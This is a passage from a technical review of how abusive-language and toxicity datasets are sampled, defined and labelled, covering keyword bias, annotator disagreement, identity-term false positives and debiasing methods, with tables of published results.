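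The author of a tweet was a second false signal. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A model can do well on such data by learning to recognise how three people write. Two research teams had reported that adding author information improved their classifiers, but both had tested the idea only on this dataset.

These signals were of little use on other datasets. A classifier trained on the Waseem dataset scored between 53 and 62 on the other five, whereas classifiers trained on the Kaggle and Founta datasets scored about 85 on each other's data. However, the six datasets differ in platform, size, share of abuse and labelling scheme as well as in sampling, and any of these could affect the scores.

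### A test with the source held constant

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of these differences by applying several sampling rules to the same source. They drew sets of 20,000 posts from each of two datasets, the Kaggle dataset of Wikipedia comments and a larger one of about 1.8 million posts from the Civil Comments platform. They drew some sets at random and others using a wide list of topic words that were not themselves abusive, such as "immigration" and "feminism". From Civil Comments they also drew posts containing the word "Trump". The last column below averages the F1 scores they report for the two classes, which makes it roughly comparable with the table above.

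| Source | Sampling | Abusive | F1, abusive class | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| Wikipedia | Wide topics | 6.2% | 52.0 | 74.8 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 | 64.9 |
| Civil Comments | Wide topics | 9.3% | 28.9 | 62.2 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 | 66.3 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling rule, and the averages support them. Changing the source while keeping the sampling random moves the average by 16 points, while switching from random sampling to wide topics moves it by about 7 points on Wikipedia and 3 on Civil Comments. But they describe the effect of sampling as about 1%, which understates it for abusive posts, the class that matters most, where F1 fell by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. The choice of topic also made a large difference. The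 "Trump" sample scored ten points higher on abusive posts than the wide-topic sample from the same source, though its higher share of abuse may account for part of the gap.

Wiegand and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets mainly to sampling, while Razo and Kübler attribute them mainly to the source. In Wiegand and colleagues' 2019 comparison, datasets from biased sampling were up to 58% abusive, while topic sampling in Razo and Kübler's 2020 study never raised the share above 14%. The papers also disagree about explicit abuse. Topic sampling did not reduce its share in the 2020 samples, which was 64% with random sampling and 65% with topic sampling on Wikipedia, and 32% and 39%, respectively, on Civil Comments.

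This last disagreement is partly about measurement. Razo and Kübler found that the lexicon from the 2019 study matched at least one word in 77% of the harmless Wikipedia posts in their random sample. They had three native speakers vet a shorter version of the lexicon, which contained words such as "aloof" and "gossip", and kept only 151 words. The explicit shares in the 2019 table are therefore less reliable than they look, although the ranking of the datasets may still be right.

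The 2020 experiment, however, provides little evidence about false signals. Razo and Kübler trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, where a word like "football" helps the score. They also drew from collections that other people had assembled, so they could not reproduce a live search of Twitter in which three accounts supply most of the abuse. Their results weaken the claim that topic sampling explains why some datasets are harder than others, but not the finding that a classifier flagged 70% of ordinary sports tweets.

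### Casting a wider net

Several groups have tried to keep the efficiency of searching while reaching text that a fixed list would miss. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, borrowed a method called pooling from research on search engines, where judges read only the documents that at least one of several systems ranks highly. They started from a large random sample of tweets and proceeded as follows:

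1. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets.
2. Every resulting model scored every tweet in the sample.
3. A tweet entered the pool if any model scored it above a threshold.
4. They drew tweets at random from the pool and sent them to annotators.

In the formula, s(x) is the same for every tweet in the pool and zero for the rest, so the method misses only what all the models miss. The random draw in the last step matters because an earlier attempt to label only the top-ranked tweets produced a less varied set of hateful tweets.

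To measure the gain, they defined relative coverage as

100 × (hateful posts without a known hate word) ÷ (hateful posts with one)

About 12.7% of the hateful posts in the pooled dataset had no known hate word, compared with 9.4% in the Founta dataset, which mixes keyword search with random sampling. The study counts this share as 0% for datasets built by keyword search alone. The gain in coverage is modest, but the pooled dataset also had a higher proportion of hateful tweets, at 14.1% compared with 5.0% in the Founta dataset.

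At least four of the five datasets used to train the models behind the pool came from keyword searches, so the models shared a blind spot. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest avoiding it with active learning that starts from a few seed examples. Their labels are also noisy, with annotators agreeing only 72% of the time. When they trained a classifier on part of the pooled data and tested it on the rest, it found 55% of the hateful tweets that contained a known hate word but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a dataset needs to include enough hateful tweets without known hate words for a classifier to learn from them.

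Pooling requires existing datasets, which many languages lack. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) worked on Tigrinya, which has about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. About 64% of the Tigrinya comments they collected from YouTube used Latin letters with improvised spellings, which most fixed keyword lists would miss. They trained word embeddings on 4.1 million comments, picked seed words by hand, and expanded the list to 8,728 words by adding each word's nearest neighbours in three rounds, taking 50, then 25, then 10 per word. They then selected 15,000 comments that covered every word at least twice, and added 5,000 random comments as a control.

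Annotators labelled 65.2% of the comments from the expanded list as abusive, compared with 14.3% of the random ones. The selected comments were also more varied than comments found with existing lists of toxic words, with a ratio of different words to total words of 0.276, compared with 0.182. Some of that variety follows from the requirement to cover every word. Gaim and colleagues did not test whether a classifier trained on these comments recognises more kinds of abuse, and they restricted the dataset to overt abuse. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper by Wiegand and others, argues that the design of existing datasets makes implicit abuse hard to learn.

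Keyword search does not always leave a classifier dependent on the keywords. For each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, Koch and colleagues combined 1,500 comments found by keyword with 1,500 random ones and 200 that contained no keyword. The best classifier they trained scored an F1 of 0.83 on the whole set and 0.84 on the random part when deciding whether a comment referred to gender. This is an easier case than detecting hate, because nearly half of the training data was random and words such as "woman" are good evidence that a comment refers to gender. On the harder task of judging whether a comment was negative, neutral or positive about gender, the same classifier scored 0.67 on the whole set and 0.64 on the random part.

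### Choosing the harmless examples

A seed set also needs harmless examples, and their source affects what the classifier learns. The simplest approach is to take random posts and assume they are harmless, which is nearly always right when harm is rare. But this makes the task too easy. Suppose "football" appears in 60% of the harmful examples and 0.5% of random posts. The word then multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60 ÷ 0.005 = 120, and the model may learn little else. If the harmless examples contain "football" just as often as the harmful ones, the multiplier is 1, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

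Keyword searches supply some of these harder examples as a by-product. In the invented example at the start of this section, 1,980 of the 2,540 matches were harmless. A builder who replaces them with random posts loses the harmless examples that are most useful to compare with the harmful matches. Harmless posts that contain a keyword are also harder for models to classify. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, three classifiers had an F1 of about 96 on harmless tweets without a known hate word and 86 to 87 on harmless tweets with one.

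Keeping the harmless matches is not always enough. The Waseem dataset included them, and "football" was still linked to abuse. Wiegand and colleagues recommend listing the words most strongly associated with each class, identifying those that should be neutral, and adding random posts that contain them. Tonneau and colleagues took this precaution from the start with their Nigerian dataset, drawing 50 random tweets that mentioned each of twelve communities so that the classifier would not treat the name alone as hate. People still need to label such posts. If 5% of the sports tweets in the 2019 test were abusive, marking all 500 as harmless would have introduced 25 wrong labels where correct labels matter most.

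Harmless examples can also be too narrow in subject. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, sorted an extended version of the Wikipedia comments into twenty topics. They judged eleven of these topics, such as editing, citing sources and deleting articles, to be specific to Wikipedia. Those eleven covered 58% of the harmless comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on them alone wrongly flagged many harmless tweets, apparently because the tweets did not resemble discussions about editing.

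They then trained on the full dataset minus the harmless comments on those eleven topics. The share of tweets the classifier got right rose in every class they tested: from 62% to 67% for hateful tweets, 35% to 40% for racist ones, 26% to 30% for sexist ones, 94% to 96% for generally abusive ones and 96% to 97% for harmless ones. Removing harmless comments at random caught more abuse but also raised more false alarms, so having fewer harmless examples does not explain the improvement. Performance on Wikipedia did not change. The method required no new labels, but the classifier still missed at least 60% of the racist and sexist tweets, kinds of abuse that the Wikipedia data covered thinly.

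## What academic toxicity datasets mean by harmful

Topic coverage only partly explains why the Wikipedia-trained classifier missed so many racist and sexist tweets. The annotators were also looking for different things, toxicity in the Wikipedia comments and racism and sexism in the tweets. A builder who uses a labelled dataset as a seed set also adopts its definition of harm, usually written for another purpose.

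### The datasets builders reuse most

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowdworkers whether Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Jigsaw used an extended version of their dataset, with toxicity labels, for its 2018 competition, and later released a much larger set from the Civil Comments platform. Three other commonly reused datasets come from Twitter. Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled racism and sexism. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) separated hateful tweets from abusive ones. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) labelled single sentences from the forum Stormfront in *Hate Speech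 Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*.

| Dataset | Size | What counts as harmful | Labellers | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 115,737 comments | Personal attack or harassment | At least 10 crowdworkers per comment | 11.7% |
| Wikipedia toxicity | About 160,000 comments | Rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave | 10 crowdworkers per comment | About 10% |
| Civil Comments | About 1.9 million comments | Toxic or very toxic | Several people; the label is the share who said yes | 8% at a cut-off of half |
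| Waseem | 16,914 tweets | Racism or sexism | The two researchers, with an outside reviewer | 32% |
| Davidson | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech; offensive language | At least 3 crowdworkers per tweet | 6% hate, 77% offensive |
| Founta | About 80,000 tweets | Hateful; abusive | 5 crowdworkers per tweet | 7.5% and 11% of votes |
| Stormfront | About 10,900 sentences | Hate speech against a group | Experts | 13% |

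Some of these figures depend on the version of the dataset. The Founta release that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used had 32,115 abusive or hateful tweets and 53,851 normal ones, so 37% were harmful, excluding spam. Founta and colleagues had planned to add more tweets preselected as likely to be abusive, which may explain the rise. The Stormfront row combines the three parts of the data in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), which contain 1,427 hateful sentences in total. *Is Safer Better?* (2024), a study of language model guardrails that reuses the dataset, reports only 1,119.

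### How a definition becomes the learned concept

An invented comment on a Wikipedia talk page, "Women should leave the engineering articles to people who understand them," could be labelled differently under three datasets' definitions. The Wikipedia definition of toxicity covers disrespectful comments that are likely to make a person leave the conversation. A woman editing the article might well leave, so many labellers would call the comment toxic. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The comment belittles women as a group, so it arguably fits, though a labeller could reasonably say it falls short of hatred. Founta and colleagues initially gave their labellers a definition of offensive language based on profanity and on rude or vulgar wording. The comment has neither, so labellers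 would probably consider it harmless.

"You clueless idiot, stop editing" is toxic and offensive, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't attack anyone as a member of a group.

A classifier learns these differences through the penalty it receives for each training example. Wulczyn and colleagues used a standard one called cross-entropy. For a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a score s between 0 and 1, it is:

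penalty = −[ y × log(s) + (1 − y) × log(1 − s) ]

If a model can't tell a group of comments apart, it minimizes its total penalty by giving each one a score equal to their average label. Suppose the comments are personal insults that mention no protected group. Nearly all are labelled 1 under the toxicity definition, so the model learns to score them near 1. If the same model is trained on the same comments labelled under a hate speech definition, it learns to score them near 0, because nearly all the labels are 0. Each version could do very well on a test set labelled under its own definition.

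Builders often change the definition again when they reuse a dataset. *Beyond Toxic* (Korotkova and Chung, 2023) merged Davidson's hateful and offensive tweets to get a single yes-or-no label, which raised the harmful share from about 6% to 83% without any relabelling. Korotkova and Chung trained a classifier on Davidson's tweets and both Jigsaw datasets, and it flagged a comment that used a swear word to praise a television show. The test data's labellers had marked this comment harmless because they considered what the writer meant. Korotkova and Chung point out that it would be labelled toxic in some other datasets for the profanity alone.

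### What carries over from one dataset to another

Korotkova and Chung also trained a small language model on each of these three datasets separately, then tested each version on all three and on three outside test sets. SOLID contains 3,887 tweets labelled for offensive language, which includes profanity, insults and threats. A set from the data company Surge AI contains 1,000 social media comments, half of which labellers personally found toxic. The last contains 37,352 video captions labelled for brand safety, meaning whether an advertiser would mind appearing next to them. The figures are F1 scores.

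| Test set | Trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data | Trained on Civil Comments | Trained on Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia data | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Civil Comments | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Davidson | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.995 |
| SOLID | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Surge AI | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Brand safety | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The Wikipedia-trained model's F1 of 0.90 on Davidson's tweets is weak evidence of transfer, because 83% of the test tweets are harmful under the merged label and a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.91. The transfer to SOLID is more convincing, because flagging every tweet there would score only 0.43. On the Surge AI comments, flagging everything would score 0.67, which beats the model trained on Davidson. On the brand safety captions, it would score 0.30, which beats all three models. The models do poorly on the captions mostly because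 the definitions differ. Brand safety also covers subjects such as crime and illegal drugs, which toxicity labellers had no reason to mark.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested how well their classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, transfers to tweets. They sorted the tweets into the same twenty topics as the comments and grouped the topics into three kinds. The table shows the percentage of tweets in each class that the classifier got right before they removed any training data.

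| Class of tweet | All topics | General | Insults and identity groups | Wikipedia-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 94 | 96 | 91 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 65 | 62 | 43 |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35 | 37 | 36 | 20 |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26 | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96 | 95 | 97 | 99 |

The share of tweets the classifier detects varies with topic, especially for hateful tweets, but it varies much more between classes. The classifier finds nearly all tweets labelled "abusive", a broad label for rude and hurtful language that is close to Wikipedia's "toxic". It finds a far smaller share of racist and sexist tweets, whatever their topic.

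One of the twenty topics consists almost entirely of profanity. The classifier caught 99% or 100% of the harmful tweets in that topic, including the racist and sexist ones, but recognised only 26% of the harmless ones, a rough figure because there were only about 50 of them. Still, much of what the classifier carried over from Wikipedia to Twitter seems to be the link between swearing and harm. The overall F1 doesn't reflect this. It averaged 0.90 over the harmful and harmless classes because 72% of the harmful test tweets belonged to the abusive class, which the classifier handled best.

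When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko expanded a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments of the same kind, average accuracy on the tweets stayed the same.

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews a dozen studies that test classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on, including a 2021 study by Paula Fortuna and colleagues. In that study and in Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's, broad labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive" generalised best, and finer labels for hate speech generalised less well. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the share of abusive posts in a dataset affects how well it transfers, and Fortuna and colleagues couldn't confirm that it does. Yin and Zubiaga describe F1 drops of around 30 points for older neural networks and 2 to 30 points for BERT, a language model that many researchers adapted for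 classification.

A comparison based on word meanings found Davidson's "hate speech" to be very different from Waseem's "racism" and "sexism" but fairly close to the "identity hate" label in Jigsaw's competition data. A builder who merges datasets because their labels have similar names may therefore give the model contradictory examples.

However, a low cross-dataset score doesn't always mean that a classifier has failed. If a politely worded sexist tweet falls outside the Wikipedia definition of toxicity, a classifier trained on that definition is applying it correctly when it passes the tweet. Cross-dataset tests usually change the definition, the topics and the platform at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A cleaner test would relabel the same text under another definition, as Korre does in a doctoral thesis on definitions of hate speech.

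### How labellers' views enter the labels

Davidson's labellers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but words that demean women as only offensive. Most of them presumably read the definition similarly, so adding labellers from the same pool would have reproduced the pattern. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat sexism as a milder offence, although Davidson and colleagues never wrote such a rule.

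Who the labellers are can matter for the same reason. Founta and colleagues recruited people to label English tweets through the crowdwork platform CrowdFlower, and reported that 48% were from Venezuela, under 10% were from the United States, and two thirds were men. These figures make it less safe to assume that the labels match how the people a tweet targets would read it, though they don't prove the labels are wrong. More directly, Maarten Sap and colleagues measured labellers' racist beliefs in a 2022 study and found that those with stronger ones tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts.

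One response is to use expert labellers. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, which found that amateur labellers are often unreliable at identifying abuse. Experts are likely to be more careful and consistent, but they have their own views about what counts as abuse, and a dataset labelled by two researchers mainly reflects their views.

Most datasets then reduce several people's judgements to one label by majority vote. If 10% of the available labellers belong to a targeted group, they will form a majority on a random panel of five less than 1% of the time. On other panels, members of the group can influence the label only when enough of the other labellers agree with them.

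In Davidson's data, labellers also disagreed more often about hate speech, the class that matters most, than about offensive language. A majority of labellers called about 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%. At least one labeller therefore disagreed on about three quarters of the tweets labelled as hate, compared with roughly 30% of those labelled as offensive. The 92% agreement that CrowdFlower reported for the whole dataset is a poor measure of agreement on hate speech, because three quarters of the tweets were in the offensive class.

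Wulczyn and colleagues compared two ways of turning labellers' votes into training labels. They had ten votes for each comment, so they could train one model on the majority's answer and another on the share of labellers who saw an attack. If seven of the ten saw an attack, the comment's label was 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Vote shares gave better results for all four kinds of model they tried. For the best one, the correlation between the model's ranking of the comments and the labellers' rose from 0.59 to 0.68. AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.966, even though it measured how well the model predicted the majority's answer. Training on how labellers divided over some comments evidently improved the model's predictions for others.

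A label of 0.2 records that two in ten annotators objected to a comment, but not which two. Many people who build classifiers never see these vote shares. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes the labels in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data as zeros and ones set by majority. Civil Comments does provide the shares, but Korotkova and Chung, like many others who reuse the dataset, convert them to binary labels with a threshold of one half.

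### Whether clearer rules would help

Founta and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that clearer rules can reduce this disagreement, though not remove it. They began with seven labels, five of which were for kinds of inappropriate speech. When they asked up to 20 people to judge each of 88 inappropriate tweets, the labellers were split on most of them. Founta and colleagues then dropped "cyberbullying", which hardly anyone had used and which requires repeated behaviour that a single tweet can't show. They also merged "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" into one label. With the shorter list, at least four out of five labellers agreed on almost 70% of their original 300 tweets, a large improvement. In the full dataset the figure was 56%.

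Merging the labels did improve agreement, but partly by making the question easier. People who had disagreed over whether a tweet was offensive or aggressive now gave the same answer without resolving their disagreement. Merging is worthwhile for a builder who doesn't need that distinction, but the distinction can't be recovered from the merged labels.

Wulczyn and colleagues similarly chose their question by trying several wordings on 1,000 comments and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. They also removed labellers who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right. Even so, agreement reached only 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a comparable scale, the Stormfront labellers reached about 0.61 to 0.63 on samples of roughly a thousand sentences, according to *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding* (2020).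 De Gibert and colleagues let these labellers choose whether to read the surrounding text and set aside sentences that were impossible to judge without more context.

Written rules can specify how labellers should treat quotations, reclaimed slurs or swearing between friends, and can keep two labellers from unknowingly applying different tests. But whoever writes the rules still has to decide whether a polite claim that women are bad at engineering should count as harmful, and a high agreement score only shows that the labellers followed that decision. If dataset builders choose the question that labellers agree on most easily, they may also miss subtler kinds of harm.

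### Label errors and present-day use

Some labels are wrong under the dataset's own rules. Davidson and colleagues told their labellers that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. But when they read tweets that their classifier and the labellers had classified differently, they found that labellers had marked a complaint about curiosity as hate speech, perhaps because they took "curiosity" to be a person. Labellers had also marked a protest against the name of the Washington Redskins football team as hate speech. There were missed cases too, such as a tweet describing non-white people as subhuman that labellers had not marked as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that labellers skimmed the tweets for bad words. These examples come from selected disagreements, so they don't give an error rate for the dataset.

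Even a low rate of labelling error could mean that a large share of the smaller class is mislabelled. Davidson's data has about 19,200 offensive tweets and 1,440 hateful ones. If labellers had marked 1% of the tweets that belong in the offensive class as hateful, those 190 or so tweets would make up about 13% of the hateful class. A builder who reuses the dataset for hate detection would benefit from having the whole hateful class rechecked, which would take a few days at this size.

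Researchers still rely on datasets of this kind. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, conclude that detecting toxic content still depends on collecting human-labelled data, and *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2025) compares public datasets as training material for classifiers. Neither paper shows how many commercial guard models use such datasets. OpenAI's 2022 classifier is documented as using them, and its successors may have inherited some of the same examples.

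Some builders have moved away from these datasets. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) needed to filter old books and newspapers. They found that an existing classifier trained on modern web text gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "fear" and "army". They had the language model Llama 3.1 label two million passages for five kinds of harm, and trained a new classifier on some of those passages. This removed the mismatch with web text, but they still had to define harm. They did so with a scale from 0 to 3 in the model's instructions, which they refined against just 15 passages labelled by people.

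## Identity words as false signals of harm

OpenAI's classifier gave high hate scores to "black women." and "all immigrants", and other classifiers have also treated a group's name as a sign of harm. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The sentences differ only in an identity term, a word that names a social group.

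### How a group's name comes to predict harm

People who attack a group usually name it, while its members can talk all day without doing so. In a body of comments, the name may therefore turn up much more often in abuse than elsewhere. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, measured this in 127,820 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

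P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58

So the word alone raises the chance of toxicity from about 10% to 58%. The same calculation for other terms gives very different results.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
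| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The figures for the rarest words are rough, because the published frequencies are rounded and "heterosexual" appeared in only about 40 comments. The low figure for "black" may also be misleading, because the word often describes a colour and those harmless uses could hide a much higher rate among comments about people.

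About 640 of the training comments contained "gay", roughly 370 of them toxic and 270 harmless. A model that scored all of them at 0.58 would be right on average but badly wrong about "I am a gay man", which early versions of the classifier gave a high toxicity score. The kind of network that Dixon and colleagues used can correct its estimate using the rest of the comment. But it learns to do so only if ignoring context causes enough errors in training, and 270 harmless examples were too few. Short comments are the hardest to score correctly because they contain few other words and were more often toxic in the training data.

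### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the classifier by adding harmless text to its training data. For each of the most skewed terms, they added enough to make the toxic share of examples containing the term match the share in the whole dataset, and they did this separately for comments of different lengths. By the figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 new harmless examples. In total they added 4,620, which enlarged the training set by less than 4%.

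They took the new text from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was harmless, which saved them from labelling it. When they had people label 1,000 of the samples as a check, 99.5% were harmless.

They then compared three versions of the classifier: the original, the repaired one, and a control trained with 4,620 randomly chosen article samples. They trained each version ten times. For the test, they wrote sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with about 50 identity terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They measured how unevenly a classifier treated the terms by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate (FPR) and the overall rate:

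false positive equality difference = sum over terms t of | FPR − FPR(t) |

This total fell by 29% in the repaired version and rose by 5% in the control. The corresponding total for missed toxic sentences fell by 16%, even though all the added text was harmless. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, AUROC barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

The control makes this good evidence that the mix of training examples helped cause the false alarms. All three versions had the same architecture, and the control received the same amount of article text, so extra data alone can't explain the improvement. But the repair left about 71% of the unevenness in place, even on very simple sentences and for terms the researchers had thought to list. The measure also ignores errors that all terms share, so a classifier that wrongly flagged half the harmless sentences for every term would score zero, the best possible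 score.

The harm from the remaining bias depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that deletes high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay people's lives. But a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, might publish comments on that subject sooner than others.

### Comparing scores within and across groups

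The equality difference depends on the threshold the builder sets. To avoid this dependence, Dixon and colleagues also used pinned AUC, which is based on AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. For each identity term, they mixed equal numbers of comments containing the term and comments from the full test set, then calculated the classifier's AUROC on the mixture.

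*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) warns that a group's pinned AUC depends partly on how many of its test comments are harmful. Suppose a classifier's only mistake is to score a harmless comment about the group above a harmful comment about something else, and it does this for half of such pairs. With 100 comments about the group and 100 others, half of each harmful, the pinned AUC is 0.875. If two thirds of the comments about the group are harmful instead, it rises to 0.914, although the classifier is the same. The classifier could therefore appear to treat a group better because that group attracts more abuse.

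This matters because groups do differ in that way. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people label 1.8 million online comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of them also for the identities they mention. Overall, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women and 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. They replaced pinned AUC with three separate measures, each an AUROC on a different part of the test data:

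- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless comments that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with harmful comments that don't. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmful comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value points to missed abuse.

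In the invented example, BPSN AUC stays at 0.5 when the share of harmful comments changes. That stability is desirable in a measure of how a classifier mistakes identity words for signs of harm.

Borkan and colleagues added a more sensitive measure, the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is:

gap = ½ − P(a harmless comment from the rest of the data outscores a harmless comment about the group)

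A gap of 0 means that harmless comments about the group tend to score neither higher nor lower than other harmless comments. A gap of 0.5 means that they always score higher. This can happen even when all harmless comments score below the harmful ones, so that a well-placed threshold would cause no errors.

They used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained using the repair that Dixon and colleagues developed. These are results on template sentences:

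| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap, version 1 | Gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Version 1 had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay", so it was excellent at telling hateful sentences about gay people from harmless ones. A builder who checked only sentences about gay people would have missed the problem. Version 6 made far fewer ordering mistakes and scored harmless sentences containing "gay" below most toxic ones, but it still penalized the word. Those harmless sentences outscored harmless sentences from the rest of the data about 97% of the time, compared with 98% in version 1.

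Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on templates. Version 6 did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its new examples. Its results changed much less across comments of all lengths, perhaps because the new examples did not help with longer comments, though these had shown less bias to begin with. Results did not improve for short comments that mentioned black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Jigsaw did not choose the groups at random, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it fits with the new examples having caused the improvement.

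### Training around a biased dataset

Adding examples works only for words that the builder knows are skewed. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou (2020) examined two alternatives that need no new text. Zhou trained a language model on the 86,000 non-spam tweets in the Founta dataset.

Debiased training is meant to keep the main model from relying on known shortcuts. The builder trains it alongside a simple model that receives only the counts of certain trigger words, and combines the two models' predictions. The main model gains little by learning what the simple model already supplies, so it should rely on other evidence. After training, the builder discards the simple model.

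Data filtering instead removes training examples that may teach a shortcut. AFLite discards examples that simple classifiers get right too easily. DataMaps sorts examples into easy, hard and ambiguous by how confidently a model predicts the correct label during training. Zhou kept a third of the data each time and compared the results with those from a random third.

The table shows the percentage of harmless tweets each classifier wrongly flagged, averaged over three runs. The identity column covers tweets that mention minority groups in non-offensive terms, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim".

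| Training | Identity mentions | Swear words | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no treatment | 10.2 | 64.7 | 94.2 |
| Debiased for swear words | 14.0 | 43.7 | 89.7 |
| Debiased for swear words, slurs and identity words | 11.2 | 44.6 | 90.4 |
| Random third | 9.3 | 67.2 | 94.1 |
| AFLite | 11.3 | 68.0 | 93.9 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 7.4 | 64.4 | 94.3 |
| DataMaps, hard third | 6.3 | 62.0 | 94.5 |
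| DataMaps, easy third | 5.9 | 60.3 | 94.0 |

Debiased training greatly reduced false alarms about swearing and lowered accuracy by about four points, but it did not reduce false alarms about identity words and may have increased them. This was not quite a fair test of the method on identity words, because the dataset contained hardly any word-level shortcut for it to remove. The correlation between mentioning a minority group and being toxic was only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for swear words. Zhou could not build a version aimed at identity words alone, because a simple model given only those words was right just 63% of the time.

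Filtering with DataMaps reduced false alarms about identity words by up to four percentage points. But the easy third, which produced the lowest false-alarm rate, had a stronger correlation between identity words and toxicity than the full dataset. The Bayes calculation explains why a heavily skewed word becomes a false signal, but it evidently can't predict how small changes in a dataset affect a large pretrained model. The sample was also small, with only 602 test tweets that mentioned a minority group in this way, and some of them were toxic.

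Zhou concludes from evidence on dialect and race that correcting the labels works better than either alternative. Relabelling cut the false positive rate on tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 12.7% and produced the smallest gap between how often the classifier flagged tweets by African American and by white authors. Zhou did not test relabelling for identity words, and it may help less there, because the labels on comments containing a word such as "gay" may already be correct.

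### Audits from 2025 and 2026

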